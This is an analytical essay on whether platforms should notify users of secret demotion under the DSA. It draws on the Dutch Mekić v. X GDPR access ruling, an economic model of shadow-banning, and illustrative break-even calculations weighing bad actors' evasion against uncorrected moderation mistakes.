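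Notice helps bad actors evade only if they didn't already know they had been demoted, learn something from the notice, and can use what they learn. Suppose a platform notifies 100 bad actors, and 50 of them already knew. Of the other 50, 40 read the notice and learn something from it, and half of those manage to evade the software. Notice has then helped 20 of the 100. Some of those 20 would eventually have worked out how to evade the software anyway, and for them notice adds only the harm they do in the time it saves them. These figures are invented, but a platform that wants to justify silence needs to give its own estimates.

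### What bad actors can find out anyway

Critics of secrecy argue that it misleads honest users more than automated accounts. *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš, 2025), a legal opinion on the right to see one's personal data, points out that users can often check whether a platform has removed a post, blocked an account or taken a profile out of search. Someone who runs hundreds of accounts has a strong incentive to check and can have software do it. Mekić, who had no reason to check, learned of his restriction only because other people had trouble finding him.

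This argument is strong for delisting but weaker for demotion, which a search does not reveal. Still, a large operation has more evidence than one author. Suppose the standard deviation of views per post is about equal to the average. An author whose latest post gets 80% fewer views than usual can conclude very little. But the average across the latest posts from 400 similar accounts would normally vary by only about 5%, so an 80% fall in that average would almost certainly not be chance.

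Some bad actors work on a smaller scale. A man who harasses his former partner from two or three accounts may never check whether anyone else can see his posts. People on Facebook whose comments the software secretly hid went on posting much as before, which suggests that most did not realize it. Most were probably not bad actors, but a harasser could easily be just as unaware, in which case he would learn of the demotion from a notice.

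Other small operations would notice demotion sooner, such as a scammer who needs victims to write back and will soon wonder why no one does. Demoting posts without notice therefore works best against people who neither check their visibility nor depend on replies.

Secretly hiding posts may also work less well over time. In the two-period version of Hojati and Nault's economic model, users whose posts the platform secretly hid in the first period became more suspicious in the second. This reduced the platform's gain from secrecy, sometimes to nothing.

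### What X had to show Mekić

A court has tested X's claims about evasion against X's own records. Mekić asked X for the personal data it held on him, using Article 15 of the GDPR. The data included notes from Guano, an internal system that logs X's actions on an account in date order. In July 2024 the district court ordered X to provide the notes or pay €4,000 a day. That August, X offered Mekić some information if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, and he refused, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*.

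X later released the notes with large parts blacked out. It said the full text would reveal trade secrets about its moderation, spam filters and advertising system, and it appealed. At a hearing in September 2025 it also argued that giving Mekić access would help bad actors.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026, after its judges read the unredacted notes and considered X's objections section by section. The GDPR allows a company to limit what it hands over to protect other people's rights, including trade secrets, but not to refuse everything. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) sets out the results.

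| Information | Could X withhold it? | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation labels, such as "not safe for work" | No | X could not explain why showing them to Mekić would help anyone get round its systems |
| Advertising labels | No | They gave a level of reliability and did not expose how the system worked |
| Spam filter labels | No | There were few of them, some were out of date, and X had not shown a concrete risk |
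| Account security data | No | They added little to what Mekić already knew |
| Technical data | No | X had raised only general objections |
| Exact times of automated actions | Yes | They could show the operators of automated accounts how fast X's systems respond |
| Names of staff | Yes | They were other people's personal data, and Mekić did not want them |

X still had to give the day of each automated action. The daily penalty remained in force, according to BarentsKrans, a Dutch law firm.

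The exact times were the only information that the court let X withhold because of evasion. An author needs to know that X restricted an account on 11 October, but hardly needs to know whether X took two seconds or two hours to do it. An automatic message sent the moment a restriction begins would reveal that response time. A platform could avoid this by sending the day's notices together in the evening, which would still meet Article 17's same-day deadline.

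Irion and her colleagues at the University of Amsterdam had filed their opinion in the appeal without pay and without seeing the unredacted notes. They argued that Guano records the results of moderation, such as the type of flag and penalty, but not the reasoning behind them. X had replied to this point at the hearing, saying that bad actors could compare the notes with their posts and work out which words its software reacts to. In Mekić's case the word was "kinderporno", Dutch for "child porn", and Irion and her colleagues said nobody would be surprised that X looks out for it.

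They also thought that bad actors would learn little by requesting their own notes. Much moderation combines human judgement with several kinds of software, which platforms change so often that a record can be out of date within months. If a platform has reason to doubt who is making a request, it may ask for proof of identity, which people using false names are unlikely to provide. It may also refuse part of a request from someone who systematically breaks its rules. The opinion concedes that the risk grows as people ask for more detail about how a platform reached a decision.

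The judges, who did see the notes, reached much the same conclusion, except on the exact times. But the ruling is a limited guide to whether platforms can safely notify everyone. It concerned one user, whose only known violation was a mistake, so his notes were unlikely to contain much that a spammer could use. He also had to request them under data protection law, and he received them two and a half years after the restriction. Article 17 notices go out automatically to every affected author on the day of the restriction, without proof of identity, so the safeguard against people using false names would not apply.

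The Dutch government also reads the ruling narrowly. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, van Bruggen (2026), the state secretary for justice, told parliament that the court had applied Article 15 to the facts of one case and had not reinterpreted it. She added that the ruling made clear that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

The judges in this case could compare X's argument with the records. X knows its systems better than anyone, and a penalty of €4,000 a day gave it an incentive to make its case. It still could not show that disclosing its moderation labels or spam labels would create a concrete danger. Those labels are the two kinds of information closest to what a notice contains.

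### What people do when they learn a rule

Someone who learns why a platform demoted a post may stop breaking the rule or may find a way round it. Which is easier depends partly on whether the rule describes the harm itself. A seller can comply with a ban on counterfeit pills only by not selling them. But a platform may also penalise things that tend to accompany harm, such as a missing byline, which an honest publisher can fix by naming its reporters and a hoaxer can fix by inventing one.

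Telling authors which rule they broke, as Article 17 requires, is therefore safer than telling them which signals the software relied on. The distinction is less helpful where the rule and the signal are nearly the same, as with a ban on a particular slur, because anyone who knows the rule also knows what the software is looking for.

In the Facebook and Reddit studies described earlier, people broke the rules less often after a warning or an explanation, which gives some reason for optimism. But most people in the Facebook study were probably ordinary users who had lost their temper and were not trying to defeat the software, so that study does not show how bad actors would behave.

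Economic theory is mixed on secrecy. Hojati and Nault describe work by Kominers and Shapiro that compared moderation under a policy users know and trust with moderation under one they do not know and may distrust. Without some way of building trust, moderation could block only one specific type of harmful content, which counts against secrecy. Hojati and Nault also cite a study by Wu in which stricter limits on sensitive content led creators to move from open channels to secret ones, and social harm rose. Wu studied strictness, not notice, but defenders of secrecy could argue that a bad actor who learns of a penalty might likewise move somewhere the platform cannot watch.

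### A model of secrecy without evasion

In Hojati and Nault's model, secret hiding can benefit society as a whole, but this result doesn't support platforms that fear evasion, because the model doesn't include evasion. Each user posts one item, whose extremeness never changes, and nobody opens a second account.

The most extreme users enjoy posting most, and users are worse off when the platform's moderation hides their posts. The platform has no competitors and earns the same advertising income from every member, so it wants as many members as possible.

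In one of Hojati and Nault's illustrations, the most extreme user gains 0.3 in satisfaction from posting and 0.2 from reading, and loses 0.3 if moderated. The user's satisfaction is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 if other people can see the post and 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 if the platform hides it. A user who thinks the two equally likely expects 0.2, and joins. A user notified that the post was hidden would know the satisfaction was −0.1, and would leave.

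With these numbers, and if everyone thinks there is an even chance that the platform hides posts, the model's formulas imply that 47% of people join a platform without moderation. Open removal raises this to 63% and secret hiding to 68%. But under secret hiding, nobody else sees the posts of slightly more than half the members. The platform gains from keeping these members because they look at advertisements.

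In the model, then, notice would drive away the people who stay under secrecy, and platforms would have no evasion to worry about. Platforms fear the opposite, that bad actors who learn of a penalty will come back in another form. If platforms are right, the model leaves out the behaviour that matters most.

The gain to society also depends on Hojati and Nault's choice to add up the satisfaction users expect rather than what they get. The most extreme user in the example counts as 0.2, although the platform has hidden the post and the true figure is −0.1. This treats a false belief as a benefit, which is a questionable way to judge a policy of withholding notice from users.

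In the basic model, the platform never makes mistakes. When Hojati and Nault allowed for mistakes, they found that the platform would hide posts secretly only if its software was accurate enough. They also found that if users strongly dislike moderation, the platform may prefer software that makes errors, even if better software costs nothing. Errors let some extreme posts through, which keeps more extreme users on the platform. A high error rate might therefore persist because it is profitable.

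### Comparing evasion with uncorrected mistakes

Notice can both help bad actors and correct mistakes, so we need to compare the harm from each earlier evasion with the harm from each uncorrected mistake. No platform has published the figures needed for this comparison, but a calculation with assumed figures shows what the result depends on.

Suppose a platform demotes 1,000 accounts. Of these, 200 belong to bad actors, 100 were demoted by mistake, and 700 belong to people who broke a rule, but not knowingly and repeatedly. Suppose also that notice leads one in five bad actors to evade sooner, as in the earlier example, and that 30% of wrongly demoted authors use the notice to get the mistake corrected.

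Notice then leads to 40 earlier evasions and 30 corrected mistakes. The two balance if one earlier evasion does 30/40, or three quarters, as much harm as one uncorrected mistake. If it does less, the platform should notify everyone. If it does more, silence is better. In general,

break-even ratio = (mistakes × share corrected) ÷ (bad actors × share who evade sooner).

A high ratio favours notice, because withholding it would then be justified only if an earlier evasion were very harmful. The next table applies the formula to four kinds of demotion. All the inputs are assumptions, including the share of mistakes corrected, which is 30% for all four.

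| What the platform demoted | Bad actors | Mistakes | Bad actors who evade sooner | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected spam | 97% | 1% | 10% | 0.03 |
| Accounts that seem to be approaching children | 60% | 10% | 50% | 0.1 |
| Dubious health claims | 5% | 15% | 20% | 4.5 |
| News and comment about a banned subject | 2% | 50% | 20% | 37.5 |

Figures from X, cited by Irion and colleagues, give some support for the 97% for spam. X reported taking about 4.53 million actions under its own rules in the Netherlands between October 2024 and March 2025, and labelled about 4.42 million of them as platform manipulation or spam. These figures cover every kind of action, not only demotions, and rely on X's own labels. The share of spammers who would evade sooner if notified is low because many of them probably find out anyway.

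For every 1,000 spam notices, 97 bad actors would evade sooner and three authors would get a mistake corrected. Notice would be worthwhile only if one uncorrected mistake did more than 32 times as much harm as one earlier evasion. That could be true if the mistake lost a small shop months of trade and the evasion only meant a few more days of junk. But a spammer can use what they learn from a notice on thousands of accounts, and can also mislead readers with fake likes, so it is probably better to keep spam demotions secret.

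Withholding notice from spammers is better only if notice would tell them something they don't already know. If notice helped 0.3% of them instead of 10%, the break-even ratio would be about 1. A critic who believes that automated accounts always know their own visibility should therefore favour notice even for spam. A platform that wants an exception for spam should have to show that these accounts don't always know it.

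The case for secrecy is stronger for accounts that approach children, because harm to one child after the account's owner was warned would outweigh a great many mistaken demotions. But a platform that is confident about such an account should ban it and tell the police, and the ban will alert the owner anyway. Secret demotion makes sense mainly while the platform or the police are still investigating, which justifies delaying the notice but not withholding it permanently.

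Most people who post dubious health claims are honest, and the software is often wrong about their posts. Withholding notice would be justified only if an earlier evasion did more than 4.5 times as much harm as an uncorrected mistake. That seems unlikely for most of these posts, since the platform has already decided they are harmless enough to leave online. A false cure during an epidemic could be an exception. The case for notice is clear for news and comment about a banned subject, such as Mekić's post, because the software flags far more reporters and campaigners than criminals.

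The four inputs have the same mathematical weight, so doubling the number of mistakes raises the ratio as much as halving the number of bad actors. In practice, three of the inputs vary far more than the fourth, so they determine the result in most cases. The shares of bad actors and mistakes each vary by a factor of about 50 in the table, and the harm done by an earlier evasion may vary even more, from an irritating advertisement to the abuse of a child. The fourth input, the share of mistakes corrected, could be at most about three times the 30% assumed here.

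The calculation leaves out some effects. Notice might help some of the 700 honest rule-breakers follow the rules, which would favour telling them. But bad actors might also flood the appeals system, and one who defeats the software could help others do the same, although Irion and colleagues would reply that platforms keep changing the software.

The error rate is hard to measure because users who don't know about a mistake can't report it. Facebook's estimate of 96% precision is probably too high for demotion. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, found that platforms had decided wrongly in more than 1,700 cases. But someone had chosen to contest each of these cases, so we can't tell from them how often platforms are wrong overall.

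A platform's software may also put a post in the wrong row of the table, as X's did with Mekić. This is a problem even for spam. If X got 1% of its 4.42 million manipulation and spam decisions in the Netherlands wrong, and 15% of the other 116,000 or so, it would have made about 44,000 mistakes in the first group and 17,000 in the second. Giving no notice in the first group would then hide more than twice as many mistakes as notice could reveal in the second. The DSA's spam exception is narrower than X's category, but a broader exception could easily have this effect.

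X could estimate how often its spam decisions are wrong by having people recheck a random sample. If the error rate were 1%, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 mistakes, enough for a regulator to judge the rate roughly. X could then restore those 20 accounts or posts, but the other 44,000 or so mistakes would remain uncorrected.
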